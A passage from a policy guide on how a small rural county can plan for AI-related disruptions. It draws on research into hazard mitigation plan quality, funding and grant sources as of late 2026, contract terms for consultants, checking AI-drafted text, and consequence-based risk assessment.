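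Of the 34 plan writers, 21 had searched for information in other counties' plans or offices, but only 8 said they had adopted a strategy from one. Only Grays Harbor's plan formally cited another county's. The borrowed strategies were mostly uncontroversial. Five of the six people who answered the question on education had borrowed a general awareness campaign, and four of five had borrowed a measure to strengthen critical facilities. None had borrowed a rule to reduce permitted building in floodplains. The numbers are tiny, but examples from neighbors seem to spread mainly the easier parts of a plan.

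The journal version of Feinberg's study, also called *What factors predict the quality of hazard mitigation plans in Washington State?*, recommends more contact between counties to spread knowledge. That seems reasonable and inexpensive, though the survey answers support it more than the coefficient does. For AI shocks, useful contacts may be far away, such as a county that has already lost a call center or a town that ran its water plant by hand for a week.

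### Collaboration

Feinberg expected counties that collaborated well to write better plans. Drawing on research on joint decision-making, he measured whether participants identified shared interests, discussed them properly and reached decisions together, and whether the group had the leadership, resources and information to act. Survey respondents rated statements about both, such as whether all partner organizations had access to relevant information, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

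Neither measure predicted plan quality. This is one of the study's more surprising results, because the usual advice to planners is to involve everyone.

It is also weak evidence against that advice. In eight of the 33 counties, the collaboration score comes from one respondent. Four counties have a perfect score for the ability to act together in Feinberg's data, and three of them had only one respondent. Counties with better plans also returned more surveys; for example, Snohomish County returned 22 and San Juan returned one. With measurements this rough, the model's range for the effect of one more step on that scale is about −1 to +5 points, so the data are as consistent with a useful effect as with none.

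Respondents also disagreed somewhat about whether everyone important had taken part. Twenty-four respondents, from 15 counties, said that important participants were missing, and four of them mentioned citizens. In King County, four people reported missing participants and nine said that everyone important had been there. Feinberg suggests that plans may have suffered from these absences. It is equally possible that a checklist score misses the benefits of collaboration, such as the fire chief knowing what the fire department has to do under the plan.

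### Consultants

Consultants wrote 16 of the 34 Washington plans, and county staff or committees wrote the other 18. The consultants' plans averaged 46.8 points and the others 43.1, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03). Consultants wrote the four best plans in the state, and county staff wrote the four worst.

This compares two averages without adjusting for other differences between the counties. Counties that hired consultants had received more grant money, about $201,000 on average compared with $117,000 for those that did not. At the model's rate, the extra money would explain less than one point of the gap. Other differences, such as the size of the county government, could explain more.

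Consultants' plans had the smallest advantage over staff-written plans on policies, the component where plans are weakest, scoring 4.6 out of 10 against 4.2. This difference makes up only about a tenth of the total gap, so consultants mainly wrote better descriptions, goals and procedures, and were hardly better at deciding what the county should do. In the southeast, consultants prepared most of the rural plans that Salvesen and colleagues scored, and those plans still scored low.

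Feinberg also found signs of reused text. One firm had written eight of the plans and another had written four, and plans by the same firm tended to have similar item scores. For example, Northwest Management wrote the plans for Lincoln and Okanogan counties, which had totals of 39.8 and 41.4. He suspects that firms used a template that would satisfy FEMA but might not fit each county. Because the plans were alike, he also doubts that counties learn from one another through consultants.

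The prospect of federal funding may also make plans resemble each other, whoever writes them. In *Strategic hazard mitigation planning*, Gall, Li and Friedland (2024) sorted the actions that Louisiana's parishes (counties) had proposed and found that coastal and inland parishes proposed much the same things, although their risks differ. Most of the actions were building and infrastructure projects. Gall and colleagues described the plans as largely aspirational, with no real roadmap for reducing risk. Parishes that hope for federal project money have a reason to list what it usually pays for.

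Reused text would do more harm in a plan for AI shocks than in a flood plan. Flood plans can share a lot of material because rivers behave in similar ways, but the invented county's AI risks depend on which vendor runs its billing software, when the contract ends and who can start the pumps by hand. A consultant can't know these details unless the staff share them, and Feinberg advises counties that hire consultants to give their own staff a larger part in explaining local needs.

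### State mandates

A mandate is a legal requirement from a higher level of government to prepare a plan. The Disaster Mitigation Act comes close to one, though a town can legally ignore it and give up the grants tied to it. State mandates are often stricter, and the evidence suggests they matter more for plan quality.

In *Impacts of Federal and State Hazard Mitigation Policies on Local Land Use Policy*, Berke, Lyles and Smith (2014) studied 71 local plans in Florida and North Carolina and concluded that state policy affected how the plans handled land use, but federal policy did not. Land use is the hard part of hazard planning because it involves telling owners where they may not build.

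Florida's growth management law of 1985 required every city and county to adopt a comprehensive plan, which the state reviewed. In coastal communities, the plan had to address hazards, with provisions for hurricane evacuation and limits on public spending that would encourage building in the most dangerous areas. North Carolina's Coastal Area Management Act of 1974 required land use plans only in its 20 coastal counties. Counties elsewhere in the state could write a hazard plan without a land use plan to connect it to.

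The study compares only two states, and Florida and North Carolina differ in much more than their planning laws. The federal Disaster Mitigation Act also covers both states, so the study is better evidence that state policy affects plan quality than that federal policy does not.

In *Plans Can Matter!*, Burby and Dalton (1994) used data from 176 local governments to study the related question of whether land use plans and state planning mandates limit development in hazardous areas. They found that plans can limit it.

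That answer may apply less well to hazard mitigation plans, and even less to AI plans. The governments in that research could carry out state goals through zoning, which a county can't use to regulate a software vendor. Those governments also worked six years before Congress passed the Disaster Mitigation Act, under state programs that had time to build expertise. A state that orders a plan for AI shocks next year would not have that experience.

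New Zealand's Resource Management Act of 1991 gave local councils broad aims and left the methods largely to them. Researchers call this a cooperative mandate, as opposed to a coercive one like Florida's, which prescribes what plans must contain and can punish governments that fall short. A cooperative mandate assumes that local governments are willing to plan well and that central government will help them gain the capacity to do so. In *Plan-making for Sustainability*, Ericksen, Berke and colleagues (2004) found many of the resulting plans weak. They attributed this partly to central government, which had provided too little guidance and support, and partly to the councils' limited capacity. The flexible approach is appealing for a subject as new as AI, but it is hardest for governments with the fewest staff.

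### Required updates

The federal requirement got plans written, but slowly. *Local hazard mitigation plans*, an early count based on FEMA's database, estimated that 67% of active local governments still had no approved plan three years after the original deadline. A 2009 follow-up of the eight states furthest behind showed no significant improvement. Approval rates varied greatly from state to state, and the differences didn't follow wealth or exposure to hazards. The states' own programs might explain them, but the paper did not test this.

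In *Is Time on Our Side?*, Lyles, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether plans get better with each five-year update. They compared plans from the late 2000s and the mid-2010s for 84 jurisdictions in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina. Because each place appears twice, the comparison is less open to the objection that better-run places wrote the better plans.

Of the four things the researchers scored, only public engagement improved notably. Integration, or how well the hazard plan fits with land use, transportation and other plans, improved modestly. Land use policies and property protection showed no marked improvement. The researchers concluded that planning under the Act "grossly underperforms compared with its potential". Feinberg's model, which used a quite different method, also showed no clear gain from later versions. Each later version was associated with an increase of 1.7 points,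 with a standard error of 1.4.

Lyles, the lead researcher, told the University of Kansas that the plans resemble homework on which "most just aim for the minimum standard to get by". The scores cluster just above what a government needs to stay eligible for federal money. He attributes the lack of progress on land use more to a lack of political will than to a lack of knowledge, because developers have a strong interest in keeping land use controls weak and have long been influential in local government.

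The order of the results also roughly follows what FEMA asks for. Its rules require a chance for the public to comment, which a reviewer can confirm from the plan. They also require a process for connecting the hazard plan with other local plans, which a county can describe in a paragraph. They don't require any particular land use policy. It is reasonable to guess that governments improved the parts a reviewer would check. The study had no comparison group outside the Act, so it can't show whether the plans would have been worse or out of date without required updates.

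For AI shocks, this is a reason not to require only that counties have a plan and revise it. A state that wants counties to have a tested way to run the water system by hand would do better to require the test, with a set date and a named person responsible, and to set no requirements for the rest of the plan.

### Planners on the committee

Emergency managers lead most hazard planning, and local planners, who handle zoning and development, may have no seat on the committee. In *Do planners matter?*, Lyles, Berke and Smith (2014) used regression models to test whether local planners' involvement affects how much a plan includes land use policies. The models covered three of the principles researchers use to score plans and allowed for state and local differences. The results supported involving local planners more, and Lyles and colleagues also urged federal and state officials to emphasize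 land use more.

It is plausible that committees with planners write more land use policies, because members tend to propose actions they know how to carry out. An emergency manager thinks of sirens and shelters, while a planner thinks of setbacks and rezoning. It is less certain that the planners cause the difference. A county that already takes land use seriously is more likely to employ a planner, invite them onto the committee, and write land use policies whether or not the planner takes part.

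Lyles and colleagues suggest that the finding could apply to other fields in which one profession dominates a subject that depends on another. Preparing for AI shocks seems to be one such field. The invented county may not have a planner at all, and a planner wouldn't help much with a payroll failure. The useful committee members would be the people who control the remedies: the clerk who signs software contracts, the operator of the water plant, and whoever sends out emergency notices. Including them takes their time but no extra money, so it is one of the few kinds of support that a poor county can supply for itself.

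### State staff, training and technical assistance

States also help in ways that are hard to turn into a number. Smith, Lyles and Berke (2013), in *The Role of the State in Building Local Capacity and Commitment*, assessed six of them in six states:

- state staff for hazard mitigation
- program funding and policymaking
- sharing the cost of projects
- technical assistance
- support for local awareness of hazards
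- support for local land use measures

In a companion briefing, Smith and colleagues conclude that the six states focus more on building local capacity than on providing direct assistance. Building capacity means teaching local staff to do the work, while direct assistance means doing some of it for them, as FEMA does for some communities through its direct technical assistance.

The choice between training and assistance matters a great deal to a very small government. Training suits a county that has someone to train and can keep that person. The officials in Riley and colleagues' focus groups often had no staff for the work, and several changed jobs before the study ended. Where this happens, the benefit of a workshop may be lost within two years, while a visiting expert who drafts the list of actions with the clerk leaves a written record. This is an inference from how these governments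 work. Smith and colleagues compared states' programs, and nobody has shown how much a day of training or assistance raises a plan's score.

A comparison of six states also can't separate the effects of different kinds of support, because states that spend money on staff tend to run workshops too. Feinberg notes that Georgia and North Carolina scored relatively well on policies in earlier research, and suggests that state officials could collect the best local policies from such places and share them with counties that would never look for them. Participants in the four-state focus groups asked for nearly the same thing, a database of affordable actions.

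### Comparing the kinds of support

The largest estimated effect, 6 to 7 points for citing the state plan, is also among the least robust. The evidence for state mandates is somewhat stronger but doesn't give a single figure for their effect. The last column of the table is a judgment about whether these findings apply to planning for AI, since no researcher has scored a set of plans for AI shocks.

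| Support | Effect on hazard plans | Strength of evidence | What it would mean for an AI plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong state mandate | State policy affected what plans in Florida and North Carolina did about land use | Weak to moderate; the two states differ in many other ways | A state should require a few specific things that a reviewer can check, such as a tested fallback for the water system |
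| Cooperative mandate | Many weak plans in New Zealand | Moderate for the lesson that flexibility needs support | Broad aims alone would leave a half-time emergency manager to invent the content |
| Required updates | Notable gain in public engagement, little in land use or property protection | Moderate; the same 84 places twice, but no comparison group | Revising the document is not enough; an update should include a test or a decision |
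| State guidance | 6 to 7 points of 70 for plans that cited the state plan | Weak; four counties did not cite it, and two of them drive the result | The state could publish sample risks and actions that a clerk can copy and adapt |
| Planning grants | 0.9 to 1.0 points of 70 per $100,000 | Weak for quality; Klickitat suggests more value for a first plan | Small sums are best spent on getting a first short plan written |
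| Consultants | 3.7 points of 70, hardly any of it in policies | Weak to moderate; no adjustment for other differences | A consultant can organize the work, but staff must supply the contracts, systems and names |
| Peers | 0.5 to 0.6 points of 70 per $1 billion of peers' losses | Weak; depends heavily on Clark County | Call a county that has had the same failure, even if it is otherwise unlike yours |
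| Planners on the committee | More land use policies | Moderate for the direction; planner-minded counties may explain some of it | Give seats to whoever controls contracts, water operations and public notices |
| State staff, training and technical assistance | No measured effect on scores | Untested | Ask for help with drafting first if there is nobody to train |
| Collaboration | No clear effect | Inconclusive; one respondent in eight counties | Worth doing for the working relationships, without expecting a higher score |

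## Choosing who prepares the plan and finding help

Before writing a plan for AI-related shocks, a county has to decide where to put the plan and which governments it will cover. Both decisions affect how much work the plan takes and whether anyone can change it later.

### A separate plan or an annex

Most of the material fits best in a continuity plan, which sets out how a government will maintain its essential functions, the services it must keep running or restore within a set time. Material on layoffs fits better in an economic development plan. Some rural counties have neither plan, so they can either add to their hazard plan or start a new document.

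A new document is easy to start, but officials may forget it. Few of the rural officials whom Salvesen and colleagues interviewed could describe their county's hazard plan, and they would probably know a second plan even less well. Adding a chapter to the hazard plan puts the material in front of a committee that already meets, but it also ties the material to a five-year update and a federal review that doesn't cover matters like payroll software.

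A short annex avoids most of this. The commissioners adopt it by a separate resolution from the hazard plan, so they can revise it at any meeting without sending anything to FEMA. The county adds a paragraph about the annex to the hazard plan at the next update. If state records law allows, the county should leave part of the annex unpublished, because step-by-step instructions for running the pumps by hand would also help an attacker. Tennessee counties withheld their hazard plans from researchers over a similar worry.

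### One government or several

Small governments often plan jointly, for example through a regional planning organization, which does planning work for several local governments. One such organization, the Bootheel Regional Planning Commission, covers six counties in southeastern Missouri. It asked FEMA for help finding and scoping projects in five of them, which have populations of about 12,000 to 38,000 each.

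Local governments preparing a joint AI plan could copy a rule from joint hazard plans, which must give each jurisdiction's own risks wherever they differ. The rule appears in the Southern Climate Impacts Planning Program's *Hazard Mitigation Planning Guide* (2025), a free outline that builds on the complaints of planners in the four-state focus groups. According to the guide, a plan must also explain what would happen to the assets it lists. A county without a flood map for a dam may say so, but it must then add an action to close the gap. Similarly, a county that doesn't know which of its vendors rely on AI could record that and name the person who will ask.

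Sharing the work saves less than people expect. Some of it is common to every county, such as definitions, interview questions and a menu of possible actions. The rest is local. If a regional organization does the common work, each county's fee is roughly

fee = hourly rate × (common hours ÷ number of counties + hours spent on that county)

Suppose the hourly rate is $85, the shared work takes 60 hours, and each county needs 20 hours of its own. A county acting alone pays $6,800. Three counties pay $3,400 each, and six pay $2,550 each. The fee can't fall below $1,700 per county, and sharing doesn't reduce the time each county's staff spend looking up contracts. Most of the savings come from the first two or three partners, so there's little reason to delay the project to recruit a sixth county.

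Neighbors may also use the same billing or dispatch software. That gives them more influence with the vendor, but they could all lose the system at once, and a promise to lend each other staff would then help very little. That risk is reason enough for a joint plan to list shared vendors.

### Who writes it

The figures below are planning estimates for an annex of about twelve pages in the invented county. They assume that staff time costs $40 an hour with benefits, that a consultant works 150 hours at $150 an hour, and that three counties share the regional organization. A real county should use its own rates.

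| Author | Cash | Staff hours | Total with staff time | Local knowledge | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own staff | $0 | 170 | $6,800 | High, but limited to what staff have already seen | The work stops when one person leaves or a storm hits |
| Regional planning organization | $3,400 | 110 | $7,800 | Good on the region, patchy on contracts and systems | Every member county gets nearly the same plan |
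| Consultant | $22,500 | 70 | $25,300 | Low until staff supply it | Reused text that fits no county in particular |
| University class or extension office | $2,000 | 120 | $6,800 | Low at first | The semester ends before the plan does |
| Volunteers | $0 | 130 | $5,200 | High on the community, uneven on government systems | Attendance fades, or a volunteer sees records they shouldn't |

Apart from the consultant's, the totals are close enough that they shouldn't decide the choice. A half-time emergency manager is short of hours, so the time each option frees matters more. Compared with having staff write the whole plan, the regional organization frees 60 hours for $3,400, or about $57 an hour, and the consultant frees 100 hours for $22,500, or $225 an hour. The university frees 50 hours at $40 an hour, the lowest rate, but a class works to its own calendar, and someone at the county has to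 finish what the students leave.

Preparing the plan takes staff time no matter who writes it. Even the consultant needs 70 hours from county staff, because only the clerk knows where the contracts are and only the water operator knows which valve sticks. A proposal that includes almost no staff time is a warning sign, because the firm probably plans to write most of the document without learning anything about the county.

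### Contract terms against reused text

Consultants wrote somewhat better hazard plans than county staff in Washington State, but hardly better policies, and Feinberg found signs that firms reused their text. Reuse is fine for definitions. It does damage in the facts and the actions, and a county can write the contract to prevent it there:

1. The firm hands over its last three plans for similar clients before it starts, and the county compares them with the draft. Any word processor can do this.
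2. Every action names a system, building, contract or job title in the county. For a quick test, the clerk replaces the county's name with a neighbor's. If the paragraph is still true, the firm rewrites it or deletes it.
3. The firm interviews the clerk, the water operator and whoever sends emergency notices, and gives the county its notes.
4. The firm states which parts an AI tool drafted and who checked them. NACo advises counties to put their AI policies into all contracts, including those for services, and to settle who owns the data.
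5. The county gets editable files and the right to share them with other governments.
6. The county pays 30% for the facts, 40% for the actions and the last 30% after staff have walked through one failure using the draft.

The last term is the most important because it lets the county withhold $6,750 of a $22,500 fee if the operator can't follow the page on running the pumps by hand.

NACo's other contract advice applies more to software than to planning, but the county will need it once the annex lists its vendors. NACo suggests a pilot of 60 to 90 days with real county data, a first term of one or two years instead of the usual three to five, and a right to audit how the system behaves.

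### Federal money and advisers in December 2026

For several years the obvious federal source of money was Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), a FEMA program that paid for work before disasters, but its grants were never easy for small places to win. According to the Center for American Progress' *How FEMA Can Build Rural Resilience Through Disaster Preparedness*, FEMA funded 22 of 569 applications to the program's national competition in 2020 and 53 of 788 in 2021. Applicants needed an approved hazard plan, engineering studies and a cost-benefit analysis, and they usually had to supply 25% of the money, or 10% for some disadvantaged communities. Each state also got a smaller sum without competing, which many communities used to write their hazard plans.

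FEMA ended the BRIC program in April 2025. Twenty states sued, a judge ruled that December that ending it was unlawful, and a second order in March 2026 made FEMA reopen it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026). The ruling doesn't oblige FEMA to fund any particular project. By late March 2026, FEMA had formally committed about $1 billion of the $4.6 billion it had selected for projects in the four rounds from 2020 to 2023.

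The reopened program is much less useful to a county that needs a planner. FEMA (2026) offered $1 billion, mostly for construction projects, and removed funding for hazard mitigation planning and direct technical assistance. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fiscal Year 2024 & 2025 Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026), the official funding notice, confirms that states can't spend their own allocations on writing or updating hazard plans. Applications closed on July 23. Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026), a blog post about a report by Congress's auditors, puts the median time from application to award at seven to nine months. At that pace, counties that applied on the last day would hear back between late February and late April 2027.

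The direct technical assistance is the bigger loss for places like the invented county, because it provided people to help them. After FEMA selected a community that had asked for help, the two held a kickoff meeting, signed an agreement, and prepared a needs assessment and an action plan to guide the rest of the work. FEMA offered support from before a grant application until the grant closed, and regional planning organizations could also apply. In early 2024 it was working with 74 communities, and it selected 93 more that year. FEMA's *BRIC Direct Technical Assistance Communities* includes Steelton, a Pennsylvania borough of about 6,500 people, and the Akiak Native Community in Alaska, which wanted a joint plan for four neighboring tribes.

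This list describes what the communities asked for, but not whether the help produced better plans or more grants. FEMA's March announcement doesn't explain what happens to the 167 communities already chosen, so they should call their FEMA regional offices. Other counties should treat the program as closed.

Some federal grants have resumed. *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in November 2026 FEMA was offering $400 million for flood projects and had just granted almost $900 million more for recovery and mitigation, though FEMA also expects local governments to take on more of the work. *FEMA announces $420M in grants for emergency management* (FireRescue1, 2026) covers a June announcement of money for emergency response and operations centers. None of this money is for AI shocks, but it could pay for something the county needs in any kind of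 failure, such as better communications in the emergency office. The county can ask the state hazard mitigation officer, who coordinates the grants and knows whether a recent disaster in the state has made any planning money available.

### Cybersecurity grants and the information-sharing center

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created in 2021 with $1 billion, is more relevant to AI-driven disruptions. States must spend at least 80% of their grants on services for local governments (SC Media, *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants*, 2026), and a county may receive a service instead of money.

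The future of the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program is unsettled. In May, Route Fifty's *State leaders renew call for cyber grant program’s renewal* (2026) reported that a temporary extension ran through September, that the House had voted for a long renewal, and that the Senate version would add only one year. On September 1, restoring the program topped the requests to Congress from the association of state technology chiefs (Quinlan, 2026, *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*). In November, officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress for it (StateTech Magazine, 2026, *States to Congress*). A county shouldn't budget for a new award, but it should ask its state whether any earlier money is unspent.

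The same uncertainty applies to the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns state and local governments about cyberattacks and helps them respond. Membership was free for about twenty years because the federal government subsidized it. That funding ended in the fall of 2025, and the center began charging. By June 2026, membership had fallen about 70%, from 18,574 organizations to 5,618, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

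The price of MS-ISAC membership for a small county depends mostly on which state the county is in. In June, fifteen states were paying for all their local governments. GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model* describes one such deal, which covered more than 6,000 organizations. It ran only through November 2026, so a Texas county should check whether the state renewed it. Washington State left MS-ISAC because of a state budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost access.

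Elsewhere the fee rises with the size of the budget. The invented county would probably be in the lowest tier, for operating budgets under $25 million. In June, 254 of that tier's 1,592 members, about one in six, had a discount or a free membership. The nonprofit that runs the center wouldn't say how long it would keep subsidizing fees. It's still worth asking for a discount, and the county can request a quote when it registers. Federal cybersecurity grants can also cover the fee, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*.

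The Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* lists services that remain free to counties that can't pay for membership, including security settings for common software, a tool for estimating what a ransomware attack would disrupt, and public advisories. Members usually get the advisories up to three days earlier, and longer reports about two weeks earlier. Three days matters when attackers are already using a flaw, but it matters less to a county that takes a month to install updates, which should first work on installing them faster. Another reason to join is that insurers consider membership when they set terms and pay claims.

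### Free templates and advice

NACo's technology reserve corps consists of former county technology chiefs with nearly 70 years of experience between them. Its free, short 2026 guidance suggests three steps for the first 90 days: forming a steering committee with at least one elected official, listing every AI tool in use (including employees' personal accounts), and extending existing security and data policies to cover AI. In a county with a half-time emergency manager, the planning committee should also serve as the steering committee, since the same four people would be on both.

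The guidance also recommends vendor questions from the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that shares AI templates. A ready-made list helps because a clerk who has never bought an AI product won't know to ask whether the billing company has added one to software the county already uses.

State AI offices are harder to count on because they may serve only state agencies. A county can send its state technology department one email asking whether anyone there answers questions from local governments and whether the state has contract language that a county may copy.

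### Whether AI tools can fill the gap

AI tools now read long documents and draft competent prose, so the county may reasonably ask whether it needs an outside author. The tools suit part of the job very well. Planners in the focus groups wanted a list of affordable actions, and a chatbot can suggest fifty candidates in a minute. It can also turn interview notes into paragraphs and pull dates from contracts.

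But much of the information the annex needs isn't in any document, so a tool can't find it. For example, the only person who has started the pumps by hand may have retired last year. Without local information, a tool will write a plan that could belong to any county, as a consultant might, though for less money.

Accuracy is the other problem. NACo suggests document processing as a low-risk first use of AI but gives no error rates, and a rate from other documents or an older model would be a poor guide to accuracy on this county's contracts. The county could measure its own rate, but if the clerk checks 30 extracted facts and finds no mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 10%. After *n* checks without an error, the 95% upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% would therefore take about 300 checks without an error, and the invented county may not have 300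 facts to extract.

The county should check every fact that somebody would act on. Suppose the county has 25 software and service contracts, and the tool lists each one's end date, notice period, renewal terms and support number, with the page where it found them. Checking these 100 facts at a minute and a half each takes 2.5 hours. This won't reveal a clause that the tool missed, so the clerk also spends an hour reading the three most important contracts, for water, payroll and dispatch. Reading all 25 at twenty minutes each would take more than eight hours, so the tool saves nearly five hours, worth about $190.

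Scoring the plan with a tool is less promising. Most checklist items are missing from most rural plans, so a tool that marked every item "absent" would agree with a careful human about 80% of the time while finding nothing. The fair measure is how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement a scorer closes. For the human coders of the rural plans, it comes to:

(0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

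Vendors of AI plan reviewers should be able to give this number along with the raw agreement. The county's checklist is short enough that a planner from a neighboring county can score the draft in a lunch break. An AI tool can still help before then if the emergency manager asks it to quote the sentence that meets each item, because a missing quotation is easy to see.

The people who would have to act on the text should check it. The water operator checks anything about pumps, the clerk checks contracts and payroll, the dispatcher checks how notices go out, and the county attorney checks statements about legal duties. The emergency manager then signs off on the whole text. NACo's guidance follows the same principle and includes a notice that AI may have helped draft it and that named groups of people reviewed it. The annex could include a similar notice.

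Staff also need to be careful about what they type into AI assistants. Many assistants save users' questions and reuse them by default, according to NACo, which is a particular risk when staff use free personal accounts. The county should pay for one account, turn off that reuse, and keep the pump instructions and passwords out of it.

### A route for the invented county

The invented county has an approved hazard plan but no continuity plan. It should write a short annex with two neighboring counties through their regional planning organization. The organization writes the shared sections and runs the meetings, while county staff supply the facts and choose the actions.

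| Item | Hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency manager: interviews, choice of actions, walk-through, commissioners' meeting | 60 | $2,400 |
| Clerk: contracts, payroll, checking extracted facts | 24 | $960 |
| Water operator | 12 | $480 |
| Dispatcher | 8 | $320 |
| County attorney | 6 | $240 |
| Regional planning organization, at $85 an hour | 40 | $3,400 |
| One AI subscription, four months at $30 | | $120 |
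| Total | 150 | $7,920 |

The cash cost is $3,520, about 0.03% of the general fund. The larger burden is staff time. Sixty hours is three full weeks of the emergency manager's job, or about three and a half hours a week over four months. If the county wrote everything itself, the common work would fall mostly on the same person and double the hours to 120, which could stretch a four-month project to two years.

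If the neighbors say no or the regional organization has no time, the county should start with a smaller plan. An annex that covers only water and payroll needs the operator, the clerk and a few evenings from the emergency manager. The commissioners can add the customer-service center and emergency notices the following year.

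## Assessing AI risks without modeling staff

The invented county needs a risk assessment for its annex, but nobody on its staff can build a model. It can use a consequence-based assessment, which ranks risks by what would stop working and for how long, without estimating how likely each one is. The emergency manager and the clerk could finish one in about four weeks, using roughly 24 hours of the manager's time and 10 of the clerk's. Those hours are worth $1,360 and are already budgeted for the annex.

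1. **List the essential functions.** Ten is plenty. A good way to find them is to ask each department what residents would be complaining about by Friday if nobody came to work on Monday. Two more belong on the list even though no department runs them: residents' income from the largest employer, and residents' ability to tell a real county notice from a fake one.
2. **Ask what each function depends on.** The answer may be a person, a program, a vendor, a phone line or a source of money. The person who does the job should answer, because a department head may not know which laptop runs the pumps. Anything that appears under two functions gets a mark, since one failure would stop both.
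3. **Set the longest tolerable interruption.** This is the time until somebody gets hurt or the loss becomes hard to undo. Physical facts make the best answers, such as the hours of water in the tank or the date of the next payday.
4. **Note any fallback and the date of its last test.** An untested fallback counts as none.
5. **Rank by consequence.** For each function, the two people work out

shortfall = time until the service works again − longest tolerable interruption

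A service is out until it is repaired or its fallback starts, whichever comes first. Functions with no shortfall rank last. The others rank by danger to life, then lost services or income, then lost money.

Repair times are guesses, even when a vendor's contract specifies one. The vendor probably assumed that its other customers wouldn't lose the same system on the same day.

### What to keep from FEMA's guidance

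FEMA's Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA), explained in Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 201 (CPG 201), covers technological failures and human-caused incidents as well as weather. FEMA's *National Risk and Capability Assessment* reduces the THIRA to three questions: what threats and hazards can affect the community, what impacts they would have if they occurred, and what capabilities the community should have as a result. None of the questions is about likelihood. In a companion exercise, the Stakeholder Preparedness Review, a community compares the capabilities it has with the ones it wants.

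The county should keep the three questions and the search for gaps. Its tolerable interruptions are a plain version of FEMA's capability targets, because anyone can check a target like "restore water within 14 hours."

The invented county can skip the reporting, because FEMA requires a THIRA from states, territories, urban areas and tribes that receive certain preparedness grants, not from rural counties. FEMA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates 256 responses and 88,779 hours a year for the THIRA and the review together, or about 347 hours per response. That is ten times the hours the invented county would need. The real burden may be higher. Barnosky, Lauland and colleagues (2024) concluded that FEMA's measures of the burden are likely flawed in *Improving Assessments in Emergency Management*, a RAND study that FEMA sponsored. The states in their sample averaged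 more than 2,000 hours a year on the THIRA and the risk assessment for their hazard plans combined.

Those hours don't reliably produce good information. FEMA staff told Barnosky and colleagues that a significant proportion of jurisdictions guess at their THIRA data or even manipulate them, and state and local officials often said they used the THIRA only to get grants. The county's annex has no grant attached, so its staff have little reason to guess or manipulate data. FEMA's standardized wording for impacts and targets makes results comparable across the country but doesn't help a clerk find the payroll contract, so the county can drop it.

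FEMA's methods are also limited for assessing AI risks because, according to Barnosky and colleagues, FEMA designed neither assessment to anticipate events that differ from the past. Fewer than half of the hazard-plan assessments they reviewed dealt with future or emerging threats.

### Why the method leaves out probabilities

A hazard plan has to give the probability of each hazard, although FEMA accepts general descriptions such as "low". The Southern Climate Impacts Planning Program's guide gives an easy way to estimate this probability. The planner divides the number of past events by the number of years and sorts the result into a band: very low (under 10% a year), low (10 to 29%), medium (30 to 89%) or high (above 90%).

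Suppose the customer-service center has been open for 12 years and has never closed. The formula gives 0 ÷ 12, or 0%, so the plan would rate the probability of closure very low. But 12 years without a closure is weak evidence. The record is compatible with a yearly chance of closure anywhere from zero to about 22%, because even at 22% the center would have a 5% chance of staying open for all 12 years (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). That range also assumes that the coming years will resemble the past 12, which is almost certainly false for a call center in 2026.

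An outside expert could offer a better estimate, but the county has no way to tell a good one from a bad one. The two people, who have 34 hours between them, would spend some of that time arguing about percentages instead of finding out whether anyone can start the pumps by hand.

There is a serious case for including probabilities. A ranking by consequence alone puts a $400,000 loss above a $60,000 loss, even if the first has a 1% chance each year and the second a 30% chance. On average, the first costs $4,000 a year and the second $18,000. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, argues that assessors should estimate ranges and probability distributions, which carry the uncertainty through the whole analysis instead of hiding it. A county that leaves probabilities out still makes assumptions about them when it chooses, for example, to buy a generator instead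 of building up a reserve.

Habets, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality of State Hazard Mitigation Plans*, assessed the risk sections of all fifty state plans and found that those with quantitative risk scores got higher ratings on average. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because risk assessment method was one of the three things they rated, so a plan may have earned points for using numbers. States that can score risks quantitatively also tend to have the staff to write a good plan.

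The objection about rare and common losses is correct, and the county can meet most of it with a break-even probability:

break-even probability = yearly cost of the action ÷ loss it would prevent

Two pump drills a year take about 12 staff hours, or $480. If a water outage would cost the town $60,000 and the drills would prevent it, they pay for themselves when the yearly chance of an outage is above 0.8%. The commissioners can agree that the chance is above 0.8% without knowing whether it is 3% or 15%. A backup control system at $40,000 a year would pay for itself only if the chance were above 67%, so they should insist on a real estimate before buying one. Estimating probabilities is worthwhile for expensive actions, but most of what a small county can do is inexpensive.

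### How a risk matrix can mislead

A consultant may offer a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a color or score in each cell. Matrices are popular because anyone can fill one in. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analyzes their mathematics and finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two. Two users can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because each has to decide what "severe" means.

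The planning guide's probability bands can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose the county uses those bands to score likelihood from 1 to 4, and scores severity from 1 to 3, giving a 2 to any loss between $50,000 and $500,000.

| | Yearly chance | Loss | Matrix score | Average yearly loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk A | 30% (medium, 3) | $60,000 (2) | 3 × 2 = 6 | $18,000 |
| Risk B | 28% (low, 2) | $450,000 (2) | 2 × 2 = 4 | $126,000 |

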